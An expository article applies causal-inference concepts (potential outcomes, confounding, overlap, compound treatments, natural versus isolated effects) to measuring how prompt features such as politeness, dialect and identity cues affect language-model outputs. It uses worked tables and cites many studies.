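# Estimating how much an inseparable prompt feature causes a language model's behaviour

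## Measuring what a prompt does to a model: the basic ideas

A large language model takes a piece of text, the prompt, and generates more text in reply. The reply depends on what the user asks for, and often on how they phrase it. Researchers now study prompts using causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with how much one thing changes another, not just whether the two occur together. The main example here is whether polite requests get more complete answers than curt ones. In this example, politeness is the prompt feature, meaning a property of the prompt's text whose influence on the output researchers want to measure.

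Published results on the effects of a prompt's tone vary. Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner (2026), in *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue*, simulated 18,000 cooking-help conversations with three models. The engagement-seeking prompts got replies up to 90% longer than the terse "hyper-efficient" ones, with 38% more pieces of information. Alavi, Nozari and Luangrath (2025), in *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption*, sent GPT-4-Turbo 15,961 real prompts, each in a polite and a non-polite version. The polite versions got slightly shorter replies, by about 14 tokens (words or pieces of words) out of nearly 500. Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions. ChatGPT-4o got 84.8% right when the prompts were very rude and 80.8% when they were very polite. Mehta, Saxena and Chhikara (2026), in *No Universal Courtesy*,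 found across 22,500 prompts and responses that the effects of politeness depend on the language and the model. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also finds no stable relationship between tone and performance.

Differences in models and tasks account for some of this, but the studies also compare different things. Alavi and colleagues tried to change only manners, whereas a hyper-efficient user differs from an engagement-seeking one in other ways too.

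### Potential outcomes and a worked example

Suppose a user wants a model to summarize a contract and could word the request politely or curtly. Y(1) is 1 if the model would answer the polite version completely and 0 if it would not. Y(0) is defined the same way for the curt version. Statisticians call Y(1) and Y(0) the potential outcomes of the request, because each describes what would happen under one wording, whichever wording the user chose. The effect of politeness on this request is Y(1) − Y(0). The average effect over a collection of requests is E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E stands for the average.

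A person who reads the polite letter first can't also read the curt letter first, so we can observe only one of the two responses. Schwitter, Bach and Klamm (2026), in *Text as Data and Causal Inference in Sociology*, describe this as the fundamental problem of causal inference, in which one of the two potential outcomes for any unit stays hypothetical. Researchers therefore compare groups, which can differ in more than the feature being studied.

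Suppose a company records 1,000 requests, 500 polite and 500 curt, and someone marks each reply as complete or incomplete.

| | Easy requests | Hard requests | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 368 of 400 (92%) | 62 of 100 (62%) | 430 of 500 (86%) |
| Curt | 90 of 100 (90%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 330 of 500 (66%) |
| Gap | 2 points | 2 points | 20 points |

Polite requests do 20 points better overall, but only 2 points better within both the easy and the hard requests. The overall gap is larger because polite users mostly asked for easy things, which the model completes more often whatever the tone. Difficulty is a confounder because it affects the output and is correlated with the feature.

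Giving both tones the same mix of requests removes the effect of difficulty. The record holds 500 easy and 500 hard requests, so the polite completion rate becomes half of 92% plus half of 62%, which is 77%, and the curt rate becomes half of 90% plus half of 60%, which is 75%. The difference is 2 points. The other 18 points of the raw gap come from the mix, because easy requests make up 80% of the polite group but only 20% of the curt group, and the model completes easy requests 30 points more often than hard ones (0.60 × 30 = 18). A manager who relied on the raw gap would expect a gain of 20 points from telling staff to say please, but the actual gain would be 2 points.

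Something close to this link between tone and task shows up in real use. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 250,000 conversations on Claude.ai. Conversations averaged 6.5 turns for throwaway tasks and 12.4 for high-stakes ones, and users' scores for precise wording were about a fifth higher for the high-stakes tasks. These figures measure length and precision rather than tone, but they show that people write differently when they want different things. The even split of 500 and 500 also looks more balanced than real use, since the paper's classifier labelled 81.5% of the conversations blunt, 11.6% neutral and only 5.6% polite.

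### Three assumptions

Concluding from the table that politeness *causes* a 2-point improvement requires three assumptions. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2018) sets out the usual versions for experiments, and *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2025) restates them for properties of a text.

Consistency means that the recorded result for a polite request is that request's Y(1), and the recorded result for a curt request is its Y(0). It fails when "polite" covers several wordings that affect the model differently. "Please summarise this" is polite, and so is an apologetic paragraph that ends in a request for a summary. If the model completes one more often than the other, there is no single Y(1). An "effect of politeness" therefore always depends on what Egami and colleagues call the codebook, the rule that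 turns a text into a value of the feature. Alavi and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo sort prompts into polite and non-polite, counting phrases like "could you" as polite, and 20.8% of the prompts in their final set were classed as polite. That is several times the share in the Claude.ai conversations, but the users, years and products also differ, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the codebook.

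Consistency also rules out spillover from one request to another. This assumption is plausible for separate sessions but not within a single conversation, because the polite opening is still part of the input when the model generates its fifth reply.

The second assumption, no unmeasured confounding, is that tone is unrelated to the potential outcomes among requests of the same difficulty. In symbols, the pair Y(1), Y(0) is independent of T given D, where T is tone and D is difficulty. Suppose polite users paste in the whole contract more often than curt users, who tend to only describe it, and the table doesn't record this. The model would then do better on the polite requests because it more often has the contract, and at least part of the 2 points would be due to the pasting.

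Overlap means that requests at each level of difficulty occur in both tones, so the probability of a polite wording, given the difficulty, lies strictly between 0 and 1. Without the 100 hard polite requests, the table would contain no evidence about how politeness affects the model's behaviour on hard requests. An analyst could then estimate that effect only by assuming that politeness has the same effect on hard requests as on easy ones. With two levels of difficulty, overlap is easy to check in the table, but it becomes much harder to satisfy as the analyst holds more of the text fixed.

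### When the reader is a model

Statisticians developed these ideas to study people, such as patients and voters. A language model is different because anyone who can run it can restart it. A researcher can send the polite version of a prompt, open a new session, send the curt version, and repeat both a hundred times. The fundamental problem of causal inference therefore disappears for any two texts the researcher can write.

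In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o 198 graduate-level science questions, asking each one 100 times after "Please answer the following question" and 100 times after "I order you to answer the following question." Each potential outcome is therefore a rate rather than a yes or no. On one question the two rates differed by 61 percentage points, and on another by 63 points in the opposite direction. These are the extremes among many questions, so they probably overstate the typical case a little, but chance alone does not produce gaps that large with 100 runs on each side. Large effects on individual questions can cancel out and leave an average effect near zero. Over the whole set, the difference was not significant at any of the three pass marks the team used.

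Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that five things together determine a model's output: the model's weights, the full text it receives, the procedure for choosing each next token, the state of the random number generator, and the numerical environment in which the computer does the calculations. A human reader's response to a text may also depend on tiredness or a bad experience with lawyers. When the model and its settings are fixed, only the input text and sampling noise affect the output, so any comparable influence would have to be in the text.

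"Sampling noise" here includes variation from sources other than the model's random sampling. Meincke and colleagues had set the randomness to zero, and the answers to many questions still varied from run to run. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, traces such variation to the software that serves the model, including which other requests the computer processes in the same batch. Swapping only the attention backend, one of the routines inside that software, changed the generated text on 39 to 55 percent of prompts. This variation does not bias the estimated effect of politeness as long as it is unrelated to tone. It could become related if someone ran every polite prompt at noon on a busy server and every curt one at midnight. Shuffling the order of the runs is enough to prevent that.

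The text itself remains a difficulty because its properties tend to occur together. In an example from Lin and colleagues, funny film scripts also tend to be cheerful and optimistic, so comparing funny with unfunny scripts picks up some of the effect of cheerfulness. Prompts that researchers write for an experiment have the same problem. Kumar and Dobariya (2026), in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, put one of seven opening sentences or short passages, from sycophantic to threatening, before 570 exam questions and sent them to four models. They took care to keep the openings about equally long. Accuracy varied by at most 3 points between tones, while output length varied by as much as 44.3%.

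However, the openings differ in more than tone. The rude one includes an order not to "give any extra text", and on GPT-4o it led to the shortest replies, averaging 223 tokens against 277 for the polite one. A model that follows instructions would also shorten its reply if the user asked politely for no extra text. The 44.3% figure, from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, has a similar problem. It compares the polite opening, which tells the model to evaluate the question carefully, with the neutral opening, which tells it to provide a single letter. The experiment shows that these seven openings lead to replies of different lengths, but it cannot show that tone is the reason.

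*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a paper on using language models in psychology, describes a cultural study with the same problem. The researchers used Chinese prompts to simulate Chinese subjects and English prompts to simulate American ones, so any difference between the two sets of answers could come from the simulated culture or from the language of the prompt.

### Query access and conversation logs

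The advantages described so far of studying a model depend on query access, the ability to run chosen prompts through the model. Many analysts have only log data, a record of past conversations. A log usually contains the user's messages and the model's replies, but the model may have received much more input than the user's messages. Anything the log omits is an unmeasured confounder, as it would be in a study of people.

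One such omission is the system prompt, the instructions that an operator puts before the user's message and that the user often never sees. Suppose a log combines conversations from a law firm's assistant, which is told to be exhaustive, and a shopping assistant, which is told to be brief. If lawyers write more politely than shoppers, politeness will appear to produce long and thorough answers. Stored memory can cause the same problem. Some products add notes from a user's earlier sessions to the input, and a habitually polite user may also have once asked for detailed replies.

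Earlier turns of a conversation also matter, and an analyst who studies prompts one at a time can easily overlook them even when they are available. In *How To Do Things With Prompts*, Šekrst and Karlić (2026) sampled 1,000 prompts from shared ChatGPT conversations of 2023 and 1,000 from those of 2025. Only 462 of the 2023 prompts and 417 of the 2025 prompts opened a conversation, and the rest relied on earlier turns. A curt "no, shorter" in the sixth turn, for example, follows a disappointing reply, and disappointing replies are probably more common when requests are difficult.

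Differences between model versions can also distort the estimate. Šekrst and Karlić found that markers of politeness were less common in the 2025 prompts than in the 2023 ones, and models also changed over those two years. If the newer models give more complete answers, a log that pools both years will make politeness look harmful even if it has no effect. Pooling of this kind is common. WildChat, a public collection that many researchers use, contains 1,039,785 conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, and according to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) they come mainly from GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. The analyst can compare prompts answered by the same model if the log records which model replied, but otherwise has to guess the model from the dates.

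A study can also combine the two kinds of data. Alavi and colleagues took their prompts from WildChat but discarded the logged replies and sent the prompts to the model again. This keeps the variety of real prompts. Because the same model receives both versions of each prompt under the same conditions, hidden context such as an undisclosed system prompt cannot confound the comparison, although it may change the size of the effect. The team used only the first message of each conversation, so the result does not cover later turns.

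### Clean edits, and features that have none

With query access, some effects are easy to measure, such as whether a full stop at the end of a request changes the answer. We can write each request in a collection with and without the full stop, run both versions many times, and average the differences. Every request appears on both sides of the comparison, so difficulty cannot confound it and overlap holds. Consistency holds because a full stop has only one form. When an edit changes the feature and nothing else the model may respond to, this comparison is enough to estimate the feature's effect, and no statistical correction could improve on it.

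The full stop can be changed on its own because the feature is a string of characters. So can the word "please", if the question is what that word does. To make a curt request polite, however, a writer turns a command into a question, adds a hedge, and perhaps gives a reason, and each of these can affect the reply apart from any courtesy it expresses. Alavi and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo to change only the tone of each prompt, but it sometimes corrected the user's grammar too. They dropped every pair whose two versions differed by more than five tokens, checked 100 of the dropped pairs, and found that grammar repairs explained most of the large differences. Repairs that swap one word for another of the same length can still pass this filter.

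Dialect is even harder to change on its own. Rewriting a request from African American English into Standard American English changes its grammar, vocabulary, spelling and what it suggests about the writer, and every version of the request is in some dialect. Framing is also hard to isolate. "Why is this policy harmful?" and "Is this policy harmful?" differ in slant, but they are also different questions, and a complete answer to one would not fully answer the other. Tone, dialect and framing are inseparable features, meaning that no available edit changes one of them without also changing other properties the model may respond to.

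Arguably, nearly every interesting feature is like this. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue that any edit meant to change an attribute also changes the incidental wording that carries it. Switching the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions changed the model's answer in 14.9% of cases, while just paraphrasing a sentence changed it in 14.1%.

Without a clean edit, "the effect of politeness" is ambiguous, because it may or may not include the effects of things that usually accompany politeness. Several methods still try to measure such effects. Corrected rewriting uses a language model to rewrite the prompts, then estimates the effect of any accidental changes and subtracts it. Statistical adjustment compares prompts that have the feature with prompts that lack it but whose text is otherwise alike. An instrumental variable is a source of variation that shifts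 the feature, is unrelated to the confounders, and can affect the output only through the feature. Negative controls are comparisons in which the effect should be zero, so any difference reveals bias or general instability. Proxy methods correct for context missing from the log by combining two measured variables that each carry some information about it. Sensitivity analysis calculates how badly an assumption would have to fail to change the conclusion, but it doesn't remove any bias.

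## What "the effect of the feature" can mean

We can't say whether any of these methods works until we know what quantity it should estimate. Statisticians call this quantity the estimand, and researchers state it before they choose a method. There is only one sensible estimand for the effect of a full stop, but there are several for politeness or dialect. These can differ in sign, and one of them may not exist. Much depends on how hard it is to separate the feature from the rest of the prompt.

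### Three grades of inseparability

We can write a prompt as a pair (a, c), where a is 1 if the prompt has the feature and 0 if it does not, and c is the rest of the text. A clean edit changes a without changing c. Strictly, only the properties of c that the model may respond to need to stay the same, but nobody has a full list of those.

Some features are correlated with the rest of the text but can still be edited cleanly. In the prompts people write, the distribution of c differs between a = 1 and a = 0. An example is profanity in the message "Where the hell is my refund? This is the third time I've asked." People swear more when they are angry, so if a log shows that messages with swearing get more apologetic replies, we can't tell from the log alone whether the model is responding to the swearing or to the anger. But we can delete "the hell" and keep the complaint and most of the anger,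 so profanity is not an inseparable feature by the definition above, even though it looks like one to an analyst who has only the log.

The deletion probably does make the message a little less angry, though. If the researcher wants to measure the effect of the words "the hell", that drop in anger is part of the effect and the edit is clean. But measuring the effect of swearing at a fixed level of anger makes anger part of c. The deletion then changes c too, so profanity is harder to separate than it seemed. The grade therefore depends on how the researcher separates the feature from the rest, as well as on the feature itself.

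Tone is entangled with the rest of the text. A polite and a curt version with the same c both make sense, but no available edit turns one into the other. Adding any polite device, such as "could you", also changes something else. We can still imagine a polite and a curt request that match in length, clarity and content, even if nobody can write such pairs reliably. Politeness probably consists entirely of these devices, so that a request stripped of them all has no politeness left. Tone still counts as entangled if c fixes only general properties, such as the request's length and clarity, because a writer can be polite in several ways at any given length and clarity.

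A text's dialect consists of other properties of the text, namely its grammar, vocabulary and spelling. Rewriting a request in another dialect means changing those properties, and a request that has the grammar, vocabulary and spelling of Standard American English is in Standard American English. If c includes these properties, it determines whether the feature is present, so a = h(c). Dialect can still be separated from many other properties. Two people can ask the same tax question in different dialects, for example, so dialect is no less separable from topic and task than tone is.

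### One feature, many versions

VanderWeele and Hernan (2011) address a similar problem in medicine in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, using the example of an operation that any of three surgeons might perform. They write Y(a, k) for the outcome under treatment a when the patient receives it as version k. If Y(a, k) is the same for every k, we can go back to writing Y(1) and Y(0). VanderWeele calls this condition treatment variation irrelevance. For a prompt, k is the exact wording. The condition can hold for one outcome and fail for another. For example, two polite wordings might produce summaries that are equally complete but differ in length.

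When versions do matter, the usual estimate can still be interpreted as comparing a world in which everyone has the operation, each with the surgeon they would have ended up with, to a world in which nobody does. A patient who can't choose the surgeon needs this average. But estimating it requires adjusting for extra confounders. Anything that influences both whether a patient has surgery and who performs it, such as a health plan, is now a confounder, even if it affects survival in no other way. In a conversation log, a company style guide that tells staff to be polite and also supplies the phrases would be a confounder of this kind.

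Unlike in the surgery example, the version comes before the treatment in text, because someone writes particular words and a codebook then sorts them into polite and curt. VanderWeele and Hernan also cover this order, with data on 229 older adults. They split loneliness scores, which run from 20 to 80, at 35. After adjustment, the lonelier group later scored 2.44 points higher on a 60-point scale of depressive symptoms (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 4.85). If no confounding remains, 2.44 is the result of an imaginary trial that assigns people loneliness levels. Each person in one arm gets a level drawn at random from those above 35 that occur among similar people, and each person in the other arm gets one drawn the same way from those of 35 and below. VanderWeele and Hernan concede that nobody could run this trial. They also point out that researchers who don't know what underlying treatment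 produced the groups can hardly judge whether they have adjusted for the right things.

Both difficulties are smaller when the reader is a model. The underlying treatment is the text, which the researcher has in full, and the imaginary trial is easy to run. The researcher draws polite and curt prompts of the same kind at random from a collection and sends them all to the model. The result is a well-defined average, but it depends on the collection. The "effect of politeness" can change if the wordings come from customer-service chats instead of coding sessions, even when the model is the same.

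An average over versions can also mislead someone who can choose which version to use. VanderWeele and Hernan note that a treatment can beat the control on average even when some rarely used version of the control would beat every version of the treatment. For example, a curt prompt that lists exactly what the summary must contain might outperform all the polite prompts but be too rare to raise the average for curt prompts much.

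Yang and colleagues apply this literature to prompts. They call every edit of an attribute a "compound treatment", a term from another 2011 paper by Hernan and VanderWeele, because the edit also changes incidental wording. They list three ways to deal with this. Researchers can narrow the feature until its versions no longer differ in effect, for example by studying the word "please" instead of politeness. They can vary the wording systematically and show that the effect stays stable. Or they can accept an average over versions and state the conditions under which it is meaningful. Yang and colleagues choose the last option, so they describe their own tests as measuring an average effect over particular wordings, not the effect of the attribute itself.

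### Ambiguous and fat-hand manipulations

Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, use an invented example about cholesterol to show what can go wrong when a researcher ignores the versions. In the example, LDL cholesterol causes heart disease and HDL cholesterol prevents it. Each is either low or high, and total cholesterol is medium when one is high and the other is low. The probability of heart disease is 10% for people with high HDL and low LDL, and 80% for people with low HDL and high LDL. Both groups have medium total cholesterol, so setting total cholesterol to medium has no single effect.

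The probabilities they give for the whole population imply an average risk of about 48%. A drug that brings everyone to medium could therefore cut the risk to 10% or raise it to 80%, depending on which component it changes. A researcher who only observes people with medium cholesterol would find a risk of about 61%, because the harmful combination is more common (32% of the population, against 12% for the protective one). That figure correctly describes the people observed, but none of the available drugs would produce it.

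Spirtes and Scheines think a researcher could honestly report the whole range, weight the possibilities by how likely each one seems, or say "can't tell". They call it misleading to report one value from the range with no sign that others were possible. A randomized trial gives one value in this way, because nothing in its data shows that the result depended on the choice of drug. The same is true of experiments on prompts. If a team flips a coin to decide which prompts a rewriting model will make polite, it learns the effect of that model's kind of politeness, and randomizing does not extend the result to politeness written by other models or people.

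Sometimes the ambiguity is harmless. In a second version of the example, Spirtes and Scheines set the risk of heart disease at 30% for both ways of having medium total cholesterol, so total cholesterol has a determinate effect on heart disease. It still has no determinate effect on another disease that depends on HDL alone. Researchers who can query the model can check whether the ambiguity matters by writing the same requests in a dozen polite ways and seeing whether the outputs differ by more than the sampling noise. If they don't, "the effect of politeness" on that output needs no further qualification, at least for those dozen wordings.

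An ambiguous manipulation is easy to confuse with a "fat-hand" intervention, which changes two variables together, like a thick finger that hits two piano keys. Eberhardt and Scheines, in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, rule out fat-hand interventions by requiring an ideal intervention to be a direct cause of its target and of nothing else. The rewrites by Alavi and colleagues that accidentally repaired grammar were fat-hand interventions. An ambiguous manipulation can act only on its target and still have no single effect, because the target can reach the same value in different ways.

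The two faults need different treatment. If an edit for tone also repairs grammar, a researcher can measure the grammar repairs and try to subtract their effect. The same approach fails for total cholesterol, as Dong (2022) explains in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*. If total cholesterol is the sum of HDL and one other component, and we hold the other component fixed, any change in the total is just a change in HDL, so we are studying HDL instead of total cholesterol.

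According to Dong, two studies of the same variable may disagree because the variable has no single effect, in which case researchers should consider replacing it. They may also disagree because at least one study used an intervention with side effects, and then the variable itself may be sound. Either explanation could apply to the conflicting studies of tone. Grammar repairs made by rewriters and extra instructions in openings are side effects. If the studies still disagreed after someone removed these, that would be a reason to replace "tone" with particular ways of being polite.

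Dialect adds a complication because grammar is part of it, so an edit to the grammar changes the dialect without *causing* a change of dialect. Philosophers of science have discussed the same relation between a mechanism and its parts. *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms* (2015) treats interventions on mechanisms as fat-handed, so a whole and its parts can change together without either causing the other. When a feature consists of its parts, changing them is how the edit works, so Dong does not count this as a breach of the rule for ideal interventions. A researcher who "corrects" a dialect edit for its changes to grammar subtracts part of the effect they meant to measure.

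### Natural and isolated effects

Let μ(a, c) be the model's average output over repeated runs of a prompt with feature value a and remaining text c. The output might be the reply's length or whether the reply is complete. There are two main ways to compare prompts with and without the feature.

The natural effect is the difference in output between prompts with and without the feature, including whatever usually accompanies it:

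natural effect = E[μ(1, c) | a = 1] − E[μ(0, c) | a = 0]

The first average runs over the c that comes with the feature, the second over the c that comes without it. The isolated effect is the average difference the feature makes when c has the same distribution, P*, on both sides:

isolated effect = E[μ(1, c) − μ(0, c)], with c drawn from P*

These follow the definitions of Lin and colleagues, who take the natural effect from an earlier paper, *Text-Transport* (2023). Their definitions also average over a population of human readers. With a fixed model, the average over readers becomes an average over runs.

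In the earlier table of 1,000 requests, the natural effect of politeness was 20 points and the isolated effect was 2 points. There was no need to say which P* produced the 2, because politeness helped by 2 points on easy and hard requests alike, and every weighted average of 2 and 2 is 2. That was a convenience of the example. Suppose instead that politeness hurts a little on easy requests and helps on hard ones, and keep the same mix of requests as before:

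| | Easy requests | Hard requests |
|---|---|---|
| Complete replies when polite | 88% | 66% |
| Complete replies when curt | 92% | 60% |
| Difference | −4 points | +6 points |
| Share of the polite prompts | 80% | 20% |
| Share of the curt prompts | 20% | 80% |

Lin and colleagues single out two practical choices of P*. One is the mix in the whole collection. Here that is half easy and half hard, which gives 0.5 × (−4) + 0.5 × 6 = +1 point. The other is the mix among texts that have the feature. Here those are the polite prompts, of which 80% are easy, which gives 0.8 × (−4) + 0.2 × 6 = −2 points. Both are isolated effects of politeness on the same model, calculated from the same table, but they have opposite signs. The mix among curt prompts gives a third answer, +4 points.

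Each of these effects fits a decision, and none is the "real" one. The +4 is relevant to a company deciding whether to encourage its curt users to be polite, since those are the prompts that would change. The −2 is relevant to a company considering removing courtesies from prompts before they reach the model, perhaps to save tokens. It suggests that the polite users would get slightly better replies without them. The +1 compares everyone being polite with everyone being curt, a choice few people face.

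The natural effect in this table is 83.6% − 66.4% = 17.2 points. It is the sum of −2 points from the effect of politeness on the polite users' own prompts and 19.2 points from their easier requests. So polite users get complete replies much more often, even though their politeness slightly lowers their chance of getting one. The natural effect is still the right number for some purposes, such as forecasting how many complete replies a new group of polite users will get. If the new group is expected to ask for the same sorts of things as the old one, the forecast doesn't need the isolated effects.

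Lin and colleagues' formal definition of the isolated effect leaves P* open, although they describe the effect in words as an average "over all possible variations of the rest of the text", as if there were only one such average. The definition has to leave P* open because there is no good reason to treat any one distribution over all possible texts as neutral. Some choices of P* also put weight on prompts that hardly anyone writes, such as elaborately courteous one-word follow-ups. *Text-Transport* makes a related point about experiments that assemble texts from chosen attributes. These experiments permit valid causal inference, but their texts are artificial, so the paper gives a method for carrying the results over to more natural text. A study of prompts that reports an isolated effect without describing the collection of prompts behind it leaves out part of the effect's definition.

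### The feature as written and as perceived

So far, the codebook has determined the value of a, but the model receives only the words of the prompt. "Could you possibly be bothered to read the file this time?" contains "could you", so a codebook based on such phrases would classify it as polite. A person would take it as an insult, and a capable model may well respond to it as one.

Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026) include this gap in their account of how texts affect readers. An analyst assigns a document's label or measures it from the text. The feature and the other attributes that the reader perceives are functions of the words. *The Confounder Trap* assumes that the label and the perceived feature always match. They find this natural when specific words define the feature, as "loved" and "hated" might define the sentiment of a review. It is a much stronger assumption for politeness,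 which depends on context. They also point out that assigning a different label is not the same as changing only the perceived feature, since texts with a different label may also differ in other attributes.

To say that a language model "perceives" politeness is shorthand for saying that something in its computation differs between polite and curt prompts, and that this difference influences the reply. According to Yang and colleagues, prompt edits are ambiguous in how they change what the model perceives. We can list every token that changed, but we don't know how the edit affects the model's perception, because the same tokens carry the attribute, the syntax and the word statistics.

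The two effects can differ in size. Suppose a model treats 80% of the prompts labelled polite as polite, and also 10% of those labelled curt. Suppose too that perceived politeness raises the completion rate by 10 percentage points, and that the wording affects completion in no other way. The effect of politeness as written is then (0.8 − 0.1) × 10 = 7 percentage points. This is the relevant effect for advising users on how to phrase requests, because users control only what they write. The 10-point effect is the relevant one for studying how strongly the model reacts to perceived politeness.

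Getting from one to the other takes evidence about perception, which is hard to get. Researchers can ask the model to rate how polite each prompt is, but the ratings come from a different task and may not match whatever shapes its ordinary replies. With access to the model's weights, they can look for an internal signal that tracks politeness and alter it without changing the prompt. This avoids the problem that no edit to the text changes only the tone. But the fat-hand problem may recur inside the model if the same signal also carries formality or the writer's apparent age.

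### Does a constituted feature have an isolated effect?

It can be argued that features like dialect have no isolated effect, which is a stronger claim than that the effect is hard to estimate.

1. The isolated effect is an average of differences μ(1, c) − μ(0, c), with the same c on both sides of each difference.
2. Dialect consists of grammar, vocabulary and spelling, and c includes all three.
3. So c settles the dialect, and for any given c only one of the prompts (1, c) and (0, c) can exist.
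4. A model has no output, even in principle, for a prompt that cannot exist, so every difference lacks one of its two terms.
5. An average of differences that don't exist does not exist either, whichever P* we choose.

The argument is valid and fits the assumptions of Lin and colleagues, who require overlap and note that this excludes a feature that is a deterministic function of the rest of the text. With such a feature, collecting more text would add no usable comparisons, whereas in most studies poor overlap comes from a shortage of data that a larger collection might fix.

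The analyst may get no warning of this problem. In practice, analysts adjust for a representation, a numerical summary that stands in for the text in a statistical analysis, rather than for c itself. Lin and colleagues think overlap is a reasonable assumption in practice because any representation leaves something out, and so can't fully determine the feature. That is somewhat reassuring for a correlated feature. For dialect, the software will still return an estimate, but it will reflect whichever parts of the dialect the representation happened to miss.

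The fourth premise may look like the weak one, because causal inference often considers situations that nobody can bring about. Dong, following the philosopher James Woodward, gives the example of doubling the distance to the moon. We can work out from Newton's mechanics what would happen to the tides, so the effect is well defined. The same reasoning applies to tone, because if a perfectly matched polite and curt pair exists among all possible strings of text, the model would produce some output for each, whether or not anyone ever finds the pair. It doesn't apply to dialect, because no possible string of text is in African American English while having none of its forms.

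The second premise is the one to give up, because a researcher doesn't have to put the grammar, vocabulary and spelling into c. If they belong to the feature instead, c contains the topic, the task and the facts of the request. Both versions of each request then exist, and the isolated effect can be defined as the effect of the whole bundle of grammar, vocabulary and spelling. This answers the question a user or regulator is most likely to have, which is whether people who write this way get worse answers to the same questions. No two people write a dialect identically, so the bundle has many versions, and researchers have to report whose writing they drew on.

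Some epidemiologists would call such a question too vague to answer. Hernan and Taubman objected to the claim that obesity causes deaths. They argued that a person can reach a given body-mass index by exercise or by liposuction, with different results. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* replies that if states such as obesity can't count as causes, epidemiologists must abandon a kind of research that has served them well. Dong takes a middle position, arguing that coarse variables cover more cases and are easier to measure, so they are worth keeping as long as the differences between versions stay within reasonable limits. Vagueness is less of a concern for prompts than for obesity, because researchers can publish every version they sent, and anyone who suspects that the result depends on a few odd ones can rerun the experiment without them.

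Researchers can also ask about a named component, such as the effect of nonstandard spelling with the grammar and vocabulary left alone. *Composite variable bias*, a paper about measures of body size in obesity research, recommends against using composites in general as causes or outcomes, and suggests using their component variables instead. A developer deciding what to fix will find separate effects more useful than a single figure for dialect. The effects of the components need not add up to the effect of the bundle, though. Unusual spelling and unusual grammar might each lower accuracy by 1 point alone but by 5 points together, because the model can use standard grammar to interpret unusual spelling, and standard spelling to interpret unusual grammar. A study that tested the components only separately would miss most of that loss.

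The last possible meaning is the effect of the perceived dialect, or whether the model answers differently because the prompt leads it to treat the writer as a speaker of a particular dialect. People who suspect a model of discrimination usually have this effect in mind, and estimating it requires the strongest assumptions, for the reasons given above about politeness. The bundle can have a large effect even when the perceived dialect has none. For example, a model trained mostly on standard spelling might misread unfamiliar forms and give worse answers without inferring anything about who wrote them. There would then be no prejudice to remove, and the remedy would be more training text in the dialect.

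## Identity signals: the cue, the group and the model's inference

An auditor who suspects that a model gives Black users worse advice can test this only by sending it text. The usual method is to add a cue (wording that signals an attribute) and see whether the answer changes. The cue might be a name, a dialect form or a plain statement of the user's race. The idea comes from studies of employers. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (Weinberger, 2023) describes one in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent out similar résumés under stereotypically Black or White names, and the names affected applicants' chances of a callback.

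When a cue changes a model's answer, people tend to call the result "the effect of race", a phrase that can mean several things. The effect of the cue is the change in output when one wording replaces another, such as "Tyrone" for "Scott". The effect of the model's inference is the change in output when the model treats the user as Black instead of White, whatever led it to do so. The group difference is the gap between the answers Black and White users actually get, which depends on how people in each group write.

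With a fixed model, a user's group can affect the output only through the text. If μ(s) is the average output for text s, the average for group g is the sum of P(s | g) × μ(s) over all the texts its members might send. Suppose that writing in African American English lowers the completion rate by 5 points, that 20% of Black users and 1% of White users write to the model this way, and that the two groups' prompts are otherwise alike. Dialect then adds 0.19 × 5 = 0.95 points to the gap between the groups. A cue with a 1-point effect would add about as much if nearly all Black users and hardly any White users sent it.

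### Can race or gender be a treatment?

The statistician Paul Holland argued for "no causation without manipulation", the rule that something can be a cause only if an experimenter could in principle assign it. He described causes as "experiences that units undergo and not attributes that they possess" (quoted in the online text *Causes*). In *Causation and Race* (2003), Holland concluded that race is not a causal variable because nobody can assign a person a race. Race can still alter the effect of a variable that is causal. An auditor who accepts the rule could ask whether politeness improves answers more for Black users than for White users, but not what effect the users' race has.

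One objection to Holland's concern is that the world may contain causes that experimenters can't control. Weinberger answers this by defending a weaker requirement: changing a person's race need not be feasible, but it has to make sense to vary it while their other properties stay the same. If it doesn't, saying that an applicant's race caused her not to get the job is no different from saying that her race was evidence she wouldn't get it.

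Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, avoid the problem by studying perceptions of a trait instead of the trait itself. An employer's perception of an applicant's race can change while the applicant stays the same. Weinberger agrees that this describes what a résumé experiment changes, but doubts that perception can replace race throughout a causal model. For example, the current employer's perception can't explain why past discrimination left an applicant with fewer qualifications.

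Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, break race into elements, some of which researchers can manipulate. They recommend two designs. One exposes people to a racial cue, as the résumé study did. The other compares people within a single group who differ in one element. For prompts, the second design could compare Black users who write in African American English with Black users who don't.

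In *When Your Epistemology Won't Cooperate with Reality*, Pepinsky (2014) endorsed an early version of the argument but suspected that such experiments change only the conditions under which people encounter race, not race itself or any of the sticks in the bundle. Weinberger similarly objects that a name on a résumé is a proxy for race, not a part of it. The bundle account therefore can't explain why the experimenters swapped a stereotypically Black name for a stereotypically White one rather than any other name. However, the estimated effect of the name is the same whether we call the name a part or a proxy. Sen and Wasow's metaphor also suits dialect better than names, since a way of speaking is plausibly part of belonging to a community.

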